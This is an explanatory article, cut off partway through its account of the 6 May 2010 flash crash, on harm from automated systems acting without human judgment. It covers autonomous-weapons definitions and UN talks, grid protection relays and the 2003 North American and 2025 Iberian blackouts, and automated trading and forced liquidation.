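# Harm from computers that control power grids, financial markets and weapons without human judgment

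## What it means for a computer to act without human judgment

Computers operate much of the equipment in power grids, financial markets and modern weapons. They disconnect power plants, sell shares and fire at aircraft and missiles, and many of these actions take effect before anyone has looked at them. People usually build them this way because human judgment would be too slow. A short circuit can destroy a transformer before an engineer has read the alarm, and an officer may still be identifying a missile when it reaches the ship. But a mistake made at that speed can black out a region, ruin investors or kill people. Most of the recorded harm in grids and markets came from simple rules that people had written in advance, without artificial intelligence (AI). In weapons, written rules now operate alongside image recognisers and other software that engineers train on data.

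A protection relay disconnects grid equipment when a measured value crosses a set limit. On a transmission line, sensors feed the relay a scaled-down copy of the line's current and voltage. The relay compares these with limits that an engineer entered when the line went into service. If the current stays above its limit for longer than a set delay, the relay energises a coil in a circuit breaker, the breaker's contacts spring apart and the line goes dead. For a severe fault, this can take about a tenth of a second.

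A fund manager who wants to sell a million shares on a stock exchange usually has a program sell them in pieces, because offering them all at once would push the price down. The program reads prices and trading volumes from the exchange's data feed, calculates how many shares the manager's instructions allow it to sell at that moment, and sends an order. The exchange's computer matches the order with a buyer, often within a millisecond.

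The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for warships, entered service in 1980. The U.S. Navy says it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets by itself, then checks whether they are destroyed. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) describes such guns as a last protection against threats seconds from impact, built for responses that "exceed human reaction times".

The relay, the selling program and the gun all measure something, compare the measurement with a limit or sort it into a category, and then act. No one checks during this process whether the voltage reading comes from a broken sensor, or whether the radar echo might be an airliner. A 2015 opinion article in The Conversation made a similar comparison. It said that an environmental sensor network's slogan, "sense, predict, act", also described autonomous weapons fairly well, and that the same sensor data could trigger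 automatic buying and selling of shares.

### The definition

A computer acts without human judgment when it chooses and carries out a particular act that no person assesses before it takes effect.

Automation also includes machines that carry out decisions people have made. When a control-room engineer takes a power line out of service for repairs, she presses a key, and communications equipment and motors disconnect it. The execution is automatic, but she has considered whether that particular line can be disconnected that day, given the load on neighbouring lines. Remote control also falls outside the definition, because a person still makes the decision. A pilot who steers a drone from another continent sees less than a pilot in a cockpit, and sees it later, but still looks at the target and chooses to fire.

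Militaries increasingly use decision-support systems, software that produces assessments and recommendations but applies no force. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of Project Maven, a US programme that detects and classifies objects in video and satellite imagery and marks them for human analysts. Sari writes that, by definition, at least one layer of human decision-making separates such software from any physical effect. A computer therefore does not act without human judgment when a person weighs its advice, though whether the person does so is a factual question that is harder to settle.

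Governments have debated such definitions mostly in connection with weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. The December 2025 draft from a United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), similarly describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a later meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries supported the text. The text is not law, and the review conference that followed in November gave no mandate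 to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed this to American and Russian opposition.

These official definitions describe weapons, whereas the definition above describes acts. Shortly before the adoption, the chair of the UN group stressed, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that whether the wording covers a system depends on what the system can do, not on what it was designed for. That suits arms control, where states must know which objects a rule covers, but it is too broad for explaining an injury, because a weapon that can choose its own targets may have fired at one that an officer picked.

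### Judging a class and judging a case

A person always makes some decision beforehand. An engineer chose the relay's limit, a fund manager told the program what to sell, and a ship's captain switched the gun to automatic. Each of them judged a class of cases, such as "any current above this value" or "any fast object approaching the ship", without judging the specific case that later arose.

Sari describes two readings of "selecting a target" for weapons. If it includes the operator's choice of a category, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, then people do part of the selecting even with a fully autonomous weapon. If it means only finding a particular vehicle that fits the category, then the machine does all of it, though in Sari's view this reading reaches that result by ignoring what people contributed. Under the UN group's 2025 draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human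 operator has set the parameters of the target. The chair later drew the line at a grouping that the attackers have themselves determined, so naming a particular formation counts as choosing the target, while naming a category leaves that choice to the system. The U.S. Department of Defense has a nearly identical rule, under which a particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group" and a model of tank is not.

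The more time passes between a person's decision to attack and the strike, the less clear it can be whether a person has judged the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether anyone has judged those targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the simpler example of a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. The original judgment was correct but no longer holds when the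 weapon arrives. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because their status seldom changes before the strike. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people.

The laws of war oblige an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but lawyers disagree about when this check can be completed. According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that the operator must complete it before launching the weapon. Sari replies that the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can complete the check before the weapon has found a target. Sari seems right about the facts, whatever the law requires. The same applies to trading programs and to relays, since an engineer who sets a relay's voltage limit in March cannot have assessed the particular disconnection it causes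 in August.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation usually describe the human role by its position relative to a control loop. A person *in the loop* must approve each act before it happens, a person *on the loop* can only stop an act, and a person *out of the loop* can do neither. Just Security roughly matches the first position to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, and the second to its "operator-supervised" weapons. The Pentagon counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because they can select and engage targets without further input. American policy does not require a human in the loop, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) treats the supposed requirement as a myth. The Pentagon's directive calls instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can satisfy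 in more than one way. Turkey's delegation took a similar position at the UN talks, stating for the record that it does not read the text's references to human judgment as a demand for constant direct control.

People often cause confusion by applying these labels to whole machines. The American company Anduril makes the Altius drone, which can fly an entire mission by itself, and has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts a human in the loop. The same drone fits either label, depending on how its users run it. The operator's role can also change during a mission. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator, and an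 operator who gives that input is back in the loop.

A circuit breaker on a power line can open with or without a human in the loop. A control-room engineer may order it to open, or a relay may open it automatically after measuring too much current.

An operator "on the loop" supervises a system and can stop it. Letting an act go ahead counts as human judgment if the system is slow enough for her to see what it is about to do, but not if it acts faster than she can follow.

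### Intervention time

Intervention time is the time a person needs to notice a wrong act, understand it and stop it. It has three parts:

*T*(intervention) = *t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(stop)

Let *T*(harm) be the time from the start of the wrong act until the harm is complete, and *T*(intervention) the time a supervisor needs to notice, understand and stop the act. The supervisor can prevent any of the harm only if *T*(intervention) is shorter than *T*(harm). Otherwise, the supervisor is out of the loop for that act, even with a formal right of veto.

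The middle term is usually the largest. Most people can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on, by which time a relay that clears a fault in a tenth of a second has already acted. Working out that an alarm is false, or that a program is selling for no good reason, takes from seconds to hours. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds. If the object on the radar is actually a friendly aircraft, the officer has less than ten seconds to doubt the classification and override the gun, because the gun fires before the object arrives. A display that shows the classification earlier gives the officer more time, even if the gun is no slower.

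Some wrong actions do their damage gradually, so a late veto can still prevent part of it. A program that loses a million dollars a minute will lose twenty million if its supervisors need twenty minutes to understand the fault and shut it down, and half that if they need only ten.

The Pentagon's directive comes close to this test. It defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The weapons that most need such a supervisor are often the least likely to meet that standard. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here*, a summary of a 2017 mapping study, found that most existing weapons able to acquire and engage targets by themselves were defensive. Their users meant them to fire on their own only when an engagement was too short for people to respond. The short engagements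 that justify automatic fire therefore also leave the supervisor no time for a veto. A ship that waits for an officer's approval may be sunk, so this is no argument against the gun, but the supervisor's presence cannot count as a safeguard in that engagement.

### Written rules and learned responses

A fixed-rule system responds as people specified in advance, for example "disconnect if the voltage stays above 110 per cent of normal for one second". A learned system, such as an image recogniser or an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal), responds in a way that engineers fitted to data by training. Both measure, compare or classify, and then act, but they tend to go wrong differently. Anyone with the settings of a fixed-rule relay can work out in advance what it will do at a given voltage. Its errors come from a badly chosen limit, a false measurement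 or a situation that its designers did not foresee. Nobody wrote down the rule an image recogniser uses to tell a truck from a bus, so nobody can consult that rule to predict how it will treat a picture unlike those in its training data.

In 2017, the World Economic Forum's summary still described machine learning in weapons as experimental because it was unpredictable. Automated target recognition was already about forty years old, but its performance dropped quickly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Sari wrote in 2026 that machine learning is changing this, and that autonomous weapons will probably attack more kinds of targets in more kinds of places as a result.

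People disagree about whether a learned system could itself supply the missing judgment. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that it cannot, at least in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that a soldier infers intent from context, whereas software compares pixels with statistical patterns. He names former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among those who believe more data and computing power will close such gaps. Whoever is right, a computer acts without human judgment if no person assessed the act. This definition does not assume that people judge well. Ramos is writing about an order he gave as a platoon leader in Afghanistan, which wounded two of his own men even though all the reports had agreed.

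Whether a system uses AI does not determine whether it acts without human judgment. The relay follows a written rule and acts with no human involved, while Project Maven uses machine learning but only advises people.

### Hard cases

A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell a share once its price falls to a set level. Suppose an investor who bought at 100 dollars sets the level at 90. If the price drifts down to 90, the order sells as she intended. If the price plunges for a few seconds and the next available buyer is offering 60, an ordinary stop-loss order sells at 60. She decided in general to sell if the price was at or below 90, but she never considered selling at 60 in the middle of a plunge. The computer makes that sale under a fixed rule, without human judgment, even though she wrote the rule and would bear the loss.

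A typing error is a mixed case. At Citigroup in 2022, a trader who meant to sell one quantity entered a far larger one, and an algorithm carried out the order. The size of the order was a human mistake, but the algorithm determined when to sell and how to divide it. Those individual sales fall within the definition because nobody assessed them. Any account of the harm has to include both the trader's mistake and the algorithm's sales.

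The definition excludes a cyberattack that opens circuit breakers if people chose the harm, even though it may look from the control room like a machine out of control. An intruder who opens a breaker through a stolen login is operating it by remote control, and one who leaves behind a program to open it at midnight has still chosen the act and its effect. But if software opened breakers during an intrusion that nobody had ordered, the definition would cover the act, because no person would have chosen the harm.

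The hardest case to classify is a target that an officer approves in seconds. The officer is formally in the loop, but the definition requires an assessment, and clicking to approve a target is not always one. Sari observes that automated processes can reduce the operator's role to confirmation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, also makes an assessment less likely. A quick approval can still involve judgment, since an officer who has watched a building all morning may need only two seconds. But if the officer saw only the machine's recommendation and had no means of testing it, no person assessed the strike, and it counts as an act without human judgment, like those of the relay and the gun.

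## How protective devices spread a failure across a power grid

A relay protects a faulty power line by disconnecting it, but the customers at the far end still draw the same amount of electricity, which shifts at once to other lines. If it overloads one of them, a second relay disconnects that line, and the electricity shifts again. Engineers call this a cascade, in which each automatic action creates the condition that triggers the next. In August 2003 a cascade blacked out a part of North America where about 50 million people lived. In April 2025 another blacked out Spain and Portugal, where slightly more people live. The relays followed fixed rules, and the investigators of these blackouts listed no learned system among the causes.

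### Balance, frequency and voltage

Grids store little electricity, so power plants have to generate it at the moment customers use it. Steering electricity along a chosen route is expensive. Alternating current spreads over every available path between plants and customers, and more of it takes the paths that impede it least, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

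A grid's frequency is the number of cycles its alternating current completes each second, normally 60 in North America and 50 in Europe. If plants feed in more power than customers take out, the generators speed up and the frequency rises. If they feed in less, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. All the large generators in a connected grid turn in step, so a meter plugged into a wall socket in Lisbon normally shows whether continental Europe as a whole is short of power. A frequency far from normal makes turbines vibrate and can damage their blades.

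Voltage differs from place to place on a grid. Grid Strategies' *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions* compares it to the pressure in a network of water pipes. Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. A coil, such as a motor winding, stores energy in a magnetic field and returns it twice in every cycle. A capacitor stores energy in an electric field while the coil is releasing it, and releases energy while the coil is storing it. By convention, coils "consume" reactive power and capacitors "produce" it. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that consuming reactive power lowers the voltage and producing it raises the voltage. Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so only nearby equipment can correct a voltage problem.

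A transmission line acts as a coil and as a capacitor at the same time. The net reactive power it produces is

*Q*(line) = *a* × *V*² − *b* × *I*²

where *V* is the voltage, *I* is the current, and *a* and *b* depend on how the line is built. The voltage normally changes by a few per cent, but the current can change several-fold between a busy afternoon and the middle of the night. Halving the current cuts the second term to a quarter. A line that loses most of its load can therefore turn from a consumer of reactive power into a producer, which pushes up the voltage around it. Operators counter this with conventional generators, which can consume or produce reactive power as needed, and with reactors, which are large coils that they connect to the grid to bring the voltage down.

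### What a relay can measure

An overvoltage relay measures only the voltage at one point. Transmission lines mostly have impedance relays, which divide the voltage at one end of the line by the current there. In a short circuit the voltage drops and the current surges, so the result, called the apparent impedance, falls. It falls further when the short circuit is closer to the relay.

Engineers give each relay three zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80 per cent of the line, and the relay trips (disconnects) the line with no deliberate delay if a fault occurs there. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end of the line and has a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line and has a longer delay, because it is a backup in case the relays closer to the fault fail.

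Automatic load shedding disconnects customers instead of lines. When the grid's frequency falls below a set level, relays cut power to whole districts, which brings demand back towards supply and can prevent a blackout in the rest of the region.

All these devices rely on local measurements, so they can act within a fraction of a second even when communications have failed. But the same measurement can have several causes. A low apparent impedance may come from a short circuit fifty kilometres away, or from a healthy line carrying too much current. A high voltage may come from a badly adjusted transformer nearby, or from the loss of power plants several provinces away. A falling frequency shows that supply is short, but doesn't identify the cause. An engineer with measurements from the whole region could often work out the cause, but would need minutes.

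### A cascade in numbers

Suppose three equal lines supply a city. Each can carry up to 100 units of power and is carrying 80, so the city draws 240. A tree touches one line, that line's relay disconnects it, and the other two now carry 120 each. Their relays then disconnect them, and the city loses power although two of its three lines had no fault. If each line had been carrying 60, the remaining two would have carried 90 each and stayed connected.

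For *N* equal lines, each loaded to a fraction *L* of its limit, the loss of one line multiplies the load on the others by *N*/(*N* − 1). The others fail if

*L* × *N*/(*N* − 1) > 1

which is the same as saying that *L* is greater than (*N* − 1)/*N*. Two lines can survive the loss of one only if each runs at no more than 50 per cent of its limit. For three lines the figure is 67 per cent, and for ten it is 90.

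After *k* lines have tripped, the multiplier is *N*/(*N* − *k*), which grows with every trip, so in this model a cascade does not stop by itself once it has started. Cutting demand can stop it, but a later cut has to be larger. In the example, the two remaining lines can carry a total of 200, so disconnecting 40 of the city's 240 would keep them from tripping. If another line trips first, the cut has to be 140.

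Real lines differ in length and capacity, so one may overload while its neighbour has spare capacity, and a cascade may stop where the network is dense. The model also leaves out voltage, which can drive a cascade among very lightly loaded lines.

Grid operators apply the same reasoning in the N-1 rule, which requires them to run the grid so that it can lose any one line or plant and keep the rest within emergency limits. The North American rules of 2003 gave them 30 minutes after such a loss to make the grid ready for the next one. The three lines, carrying 60 each, meet the N-1 rule. After the first trips, the other two hold at 90 each but no longer meet it, because losing either would put 180 on the last line.

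### North America, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout began with FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. Its control room relied on software that raised an alarm when a line tripped or a voltage left its permitted range. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm program stalled while it was processing an event. New data overflowed its buffers, and no further alarms appeared. FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn operators that the alarm program itself had failed. The computer that ran the program failed at 14:41. A backup computer took over the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Operators' screens normally refreshed every one to three seconds, but at times they took as long as 59 seconds.

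The computers had automatically paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who restarted the main one at 15:08, saw all its processes running and believed they had solved the problem. They did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still silent and nobody had noticed the failure. The rest of the system kept collecting correct data and sending it to neighbouring organisations, which in some respects now knew more about FirstEnergy's grid than its own operators did. American Electric Power, the utility to the south, had phoned at 14:32 about a line that had tripped and reconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. No operator told the IT staff that the alarms were not working until 15:42.

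By then FirstEnergy had lost three of its main 345-kilovolt lines, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. They had been carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency ratings, so none was overloaded. Each had touched a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, and the relays correctly disconnected it. After the first loss the grid no longer met the N-1 rule. The second loss came 26 minutes later, just within the half hour the rule allowed for recovery, but the operators had not begun to recover because they did not know they had lost a line.

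The electricity moved to smaller 138-kilovolt lines, which heated up, sagged and touched objects below them. The first of these lines tripped at 15:39, and fifteen more followed. That pushed more current through Sammis-Star, the last 345-kilovolt path from south-eastern Ohio into the north of the state. At 16:05:57 its relay tripped the line, although it had no short circuit. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force wrote that the relay "operated as it was designed to do". The task force put the current at about 120 per cent of the line's rating and the voltage at one end at about 91 per cent of normal. Dividing the voltage by the current gives an apparent impedance about a quarter lower than at normal voltage and rated current. Reactive power flows were also almost ten times their level earlier in the day, and the combination was enough for zone 3 of the relay to respond as if to a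 distant short circuit.

Automatic load shedding, in which relays disconnect some customers to reduce demand, might have prevented this. The task force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron would have brought the current on the Sammis-Star line down to 101 per cent of its rating and the voltage up to 96 per cent of normal. It concluded that the wider blackout could have been averted if people or relays had made such a cut before the line tripped. FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding in place, and its operators, who had never declared an emergency, did not try to shed load by hand.

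For the next three minutes the grid stabilized after each new loss, but then the trips came faster. The overload spread through western Ohio into Michigan, where many of the main lines tripped on zone 3 relays, or on zone 2 relays with similar settings, that were responding to heavy load instead of short circuits. By 16:10:38 these trips had cut the direct paths from the west. Eastern Michigan and northern Ohio still needed power, and it surged toward them around Lake Erie through New York and Ontario. Relays between Pennsylvania and New York treated the surge as a fault. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Parts of the United States had no electricity for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country ranged from 4 billion to 10 billion dollars.

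Sammis-Star might have failed even without the zone 3 relays, but later. At 120 per cent of its rating, the line would have kept heating up and could have sagged into something within minutes, as the smaller lines did. The task force blamed the relays mainly for how fast and how far the cascade spread, because they left operators less time to understand the problem and act. It also found that nobody had coordinated, or ever intended to coordinate, the relay settings across the north-east to limit a cascade.

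Automatic devices also helped stop the blackout from spreading. Line trips separated the unstable area from the rest of the eastern grid. Inside that area, most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces kept their electricity because their generators could meet demand once load shedding had reduced it.

The task force sorted the causes that started the blackout into four groups, all of them failures of organisations. FirstEnergy did not understand the weaknesses of its own grid, its operators did not know what was happening on it, it had not cut back its trees, and the regional coordinators who should have helped lacked the necessary data and procedures. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the industry body that wrote the reliability rules, rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause because people had made the decisions that let such a failure matter. However, NERC looked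 only for causes that preceded the Sammis-Star trip, so its findings explain why the cascade began in Ohio better than why it reached New York.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The 2003 cascade spread through lines with too much current and too little voltage. During the blackout of 28 April 2025, the voltage in Spain was too high, partly because the lines carried too little current. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Their *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes it as the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

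Wind and solar plants were supplying about 70 per cent of Spain's electricity that day, according to Bialek. Only ten conventional plants were assigned to control the voltage, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants were. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to consume reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that halved its output also halved its consumption, even if the voltage was already rising.

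At 12:03, and again at 12:19, power and voltage began to swing for several minutes. Following an agreed procedure, Spanish and French operators reconnected ten lines, reduced Spain's exports to France and disconnected some reactors. This calmed the swings but raised the voltage, because each line now carried less current and the disconnected reactors no longer consumed reactive power. The voltage was still within its limits at 12:32, so the operators had made no obvious mistake, but their decisions had used up part of the safety margin.

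The voltage then started to rise. In less than a minute, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, and smaller ones lost another 208 megawatts for reasons the panel could not establish. Rooftop solar panels also began to disconnect. The main events after that took less than half a minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage, disconnecting 355 megawatts of wind and solar power |
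| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current connection, trips |

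Each trip raised the voltage in two ways. The plant stopped consuming reactive power, and its electricity stopped flowing through the lines, which then consumed less reactive power. The higher voltage tripped more relays at the plants that were still connected. The three groups of trips removed 2,010 megawatts in 20 seconds. That is less than 8 per cent of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Spain eventually lost, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

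Relays at the borders contained the damage. According to Bialek, the link to Morocco tripped on low frequency at 12:33:20.473, and the lines to France tripped about a second later, once Spain's grid had fallen out of step with France's. Disconnecting from France kept the collapse from spreading further into Europe.

Load shedding could not prevent the blackout in Spain and Portugal. So many plants had disconnected that supply fell short of demand, the frequency dropped, and the load-shedding relays cut off customers as designed. But the plants had disconnected because of high voltage, and cutting off customers raised the voltage further, since customers' motors and other equipment stopped consuming reactive power and the lines carried even less current. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that its defence systems had worked as planned but could not contain an incident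 of this kind. Load shedding did not cause the blackout either. According to Bialek, the investigation found that blocking it would not have changed the outcome.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that engineers had designed these defences mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, and had given much less attention to overvoltage. The problem may not be unique to Spain. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that another ENTSO-E panel had blamed overvoltage for a blackout in North Macedonia.

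### Relays that tripped too early and reactors that waited

Spanish rules allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts. The voltage stayed below that limit until 12:33:18, but plants were already disconnecting. ENTSO-E's panel found that many protection settings broke the applicable rules or did not suit the needs of the grid. Some relays were set to trip at voltages at which the plant was supposed to stay connected. Others had no time delay, so a brief spike could trip them. Digital Substation notes that some relays measured the voltage away from the plant's connection to the grid, and counts at least ten trips that did not comply with the requirements. The number of non-compliant trips may be higher, because the panel could not establish why most of the 928 megawatts in the third group tripped.

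Better compliance would have helped, but the rules themselves left almost no margin. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt grids between 380 and 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed its grid to reach 435. Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they had entered service, so an older plant could obey the rules with a relay that tripped at 436. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, noted that overvoltage had frequently disconnected Spanish plants and customers before.

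These findings suggest that automatic devices acted too readily, but another suggests that Spain had automated too little. Its reactors could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to connect each one by hand. At 12:32 about 42 per cent of the reactors' capacity was idle, in part because operators had disconnected reactors during the earlier swings. Operators had 78 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the sharp increase that brought down the grid to notice the rise, choose which reactors to use and connect them. In France, Bialek writes, about half the reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

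The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and the panel recommended automatic control of reactors. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) studies the same mechanism and presents a method for predicting which overvoltage relays will trip after a disturbance. On four standard test grids, the method found fast reactive power actions that prevented further trips in every case where it classed such actions as feasible. This shows that acting quickly can help, but it does not prove that Spain's idle reactors alone would have been enough to stop the cascade.

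### No single cause, and the dispute over renewables

ENTSO-E's panel concluded that the blackout had no single root cause. A Euronews report quoted the phrase "perfect storm of multiple factors" (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). The panel's diagram of causes includes the narrow voltage margin, the manually operated reactors, the early trips, the fixed proportion of reactive power from wind and solar, and the conventional plants. Spanish rules expected conventional plants to deliver the required reactive power at least 75 per cent of the time, but some fell short, and the rules set no financial penalty for this.

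That has not settled the public argument over renewable energy, and the critics have real evidence. Drawing on Red Eléctrica's report of June 2025, the energy consultancy Watt-Logic argued that a solar plant's inverter, the electronic device that converts the panels' direct current into alternating current, had triggered the blackout by causing a voltage oscillation. It also blamed improper disconnections of wind and solar plants, and failures by the grid operator and conventional plants. ENTSO-E's panel later traced the first of the two swings to such converters in southern Spain, but found that the swings had only helped to create the conditions for the collapse. Almost all the power lost in the three groups of trips came from wind and solar plants.

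Defenders of renewables blame the conventional plants that failed to control the voltage. Grid Strategies, an American consultancy, called this failure the primary cause after reviewing the Spanish reports. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre, argues that wind and solar plants could have helped to control the voltage, but that Spain had not required them to. Red Eléctrica had identified this gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change.

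In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe even when the grid had much more inertia. Inertia slows changes in a grid's frequency and comes from the heavy spinning generators in conventional plants. Solar panels provide little of it, and some commentators blamed a lack of inertia for the collapse.

Bialek's position seems the most convincing. He thinks Spain added renewables faster than it adapted the way it ran its grid, but he doesn't think renewables themselves caused the blackout. Portugal also had a large share of wind and solar power, but it used those plants to control voltage, and it had no voltage problem until Spain's grid collapsed and brought down Portugal's.

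Responsibility for the blackout is still unsettled. The Spanish government's committee placed much of it on Red Eléctrica for scheduling the wrong mix of plants, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. Red Eléctrica disputed this and blamed the plants that had disconnected while the voltage was still within legal limits. In April 2026 Spain's competition regulator opened an investigation into Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" breaches of electricity law, and five into each of the big power companies. None had produced a result when Bialek's paper appeared in August.

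## How trading programs turn a price fall or a software fault into large losses

A program that sells shares can lower the price that other programs read, and if they respond by selling too, a small fall can become a large one. This feedback deepened the American stock market plunge of 6 May 2010 and contributed to the cryptocurrency crash of October 2025. A single faulty program can also ruin its owner. In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars because its software kept trading after completing its customers' orders.

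The 2010 selling program, the crypto exchanges' liquidation software and Knight's software all followed fixed rules. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, keep their strategies secret, but some of their programs may have included responses fitted to data.

### Order books and forced liquidation

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, gives the example of a book with 1 unit for sale at $1.00, 3 units at $1.10 and 10 units at $1.20. Someone who buys 5 units at once takes the unit at $1.00, the three at $1.10 and one at $1.20, paying an average of $1.10. The next buyer has to pay $1.20. A large seller pushes the price down in the same way, by using up the best offers to buy.

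Traders call a market liquid if they can buy or sell a lot without moving the price much. Liquidity can vanish quickly, because a trader who has offered to buy can usually withdraw the offer within milliseconds.

Many traders borrow to hold larger positions than their own money would buy. In another of Chitra's examples, a trader deposits 1,000 dollars as collateral and bets 10,000 dollars on a rising price. A 10 per cent fall would use up the whole deposit, so the exchange's computer closes the position (a forced liquidation) when the price has fallen by 9 per cent. If the price has fallen by 12 per cent before the computer can complete the sale, the trader has lost 1,200 dollars, and someone else has to cover the 200 dollars that the deposit doesn't.

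Leverage is the ratio of the position to the deposit, which is ten in this example. Some crypto exchanges allow leverage of up to 125, and at that level a price fall of 0.8 per cent uses up the deposit.

### How a small fall grows

Suppose each 1 per cent fall in the price triggers automatic sales that push it down by a further *k* per cent. An initial fall *d* then causes a second fall of *kd*, which causes a third of *k*²*d*, and so on. The total is

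*d* + *kd* + *k*²*d* + … = *d*/(1 − *k*)

as long as *k* is below 1. An initial fall of 2 per cent grows to 4 per cent if *k* is 0.5, and to 20 per cent if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before. The fall then continues until new buyers arrive, the programs have nothing left to sell or the exchange halts trading.

*k* depends on how much selling each fall triggers and how far each sale moves the price. Suppose a 1 per cent fall triggers 45 million dollars of sales, and it takes 100 million dollars of sales to push the price down by 1 per cent. Then *k* is 0.45, and an initial fall of 2 per cent grows to 3.6 per cent. If buyers withdraw half their offers, 50 million dollars of sales is enough to push the price down by 1 per cent. A 1 per cent fall still triggers 45 million dollars of sales, so *k* doubles to 0.9 and the same initial fall grows to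 20 per cent.

Pausing trading early can limit the loss. If each round of automatic selling causes a fall 0.9 times as large as the one before (*k* = 0.9), an initial fall of 2 per cent grows to about 9.4 per cent after five rounds. If the exchange stops trading at that point and buyers return, the remaining rounds may not happen.

The formula is only a rough guide. It adds percentages as if they were all percentages of the same price, and it treats *k* as constant, although *k* can change from minute to minute in a real crash.

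### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly investigated the crash of May 6, 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* contains their main findings, published that September. At 14:32 New York time on the day of the crash, with the market already falling on worries about Greek debt, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index.

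The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that did consider price and time. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

Selling in proportion to trading volume usually makes sense, because heavy trading tends to mean there are many buyers. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds from 14:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program could not distinguish these trades from real demand, so the extra volume made it sell faster. Grid relays have a similar weakness, since a healthy but heavily loaded line can produce readings like those of a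 distant short circuit.

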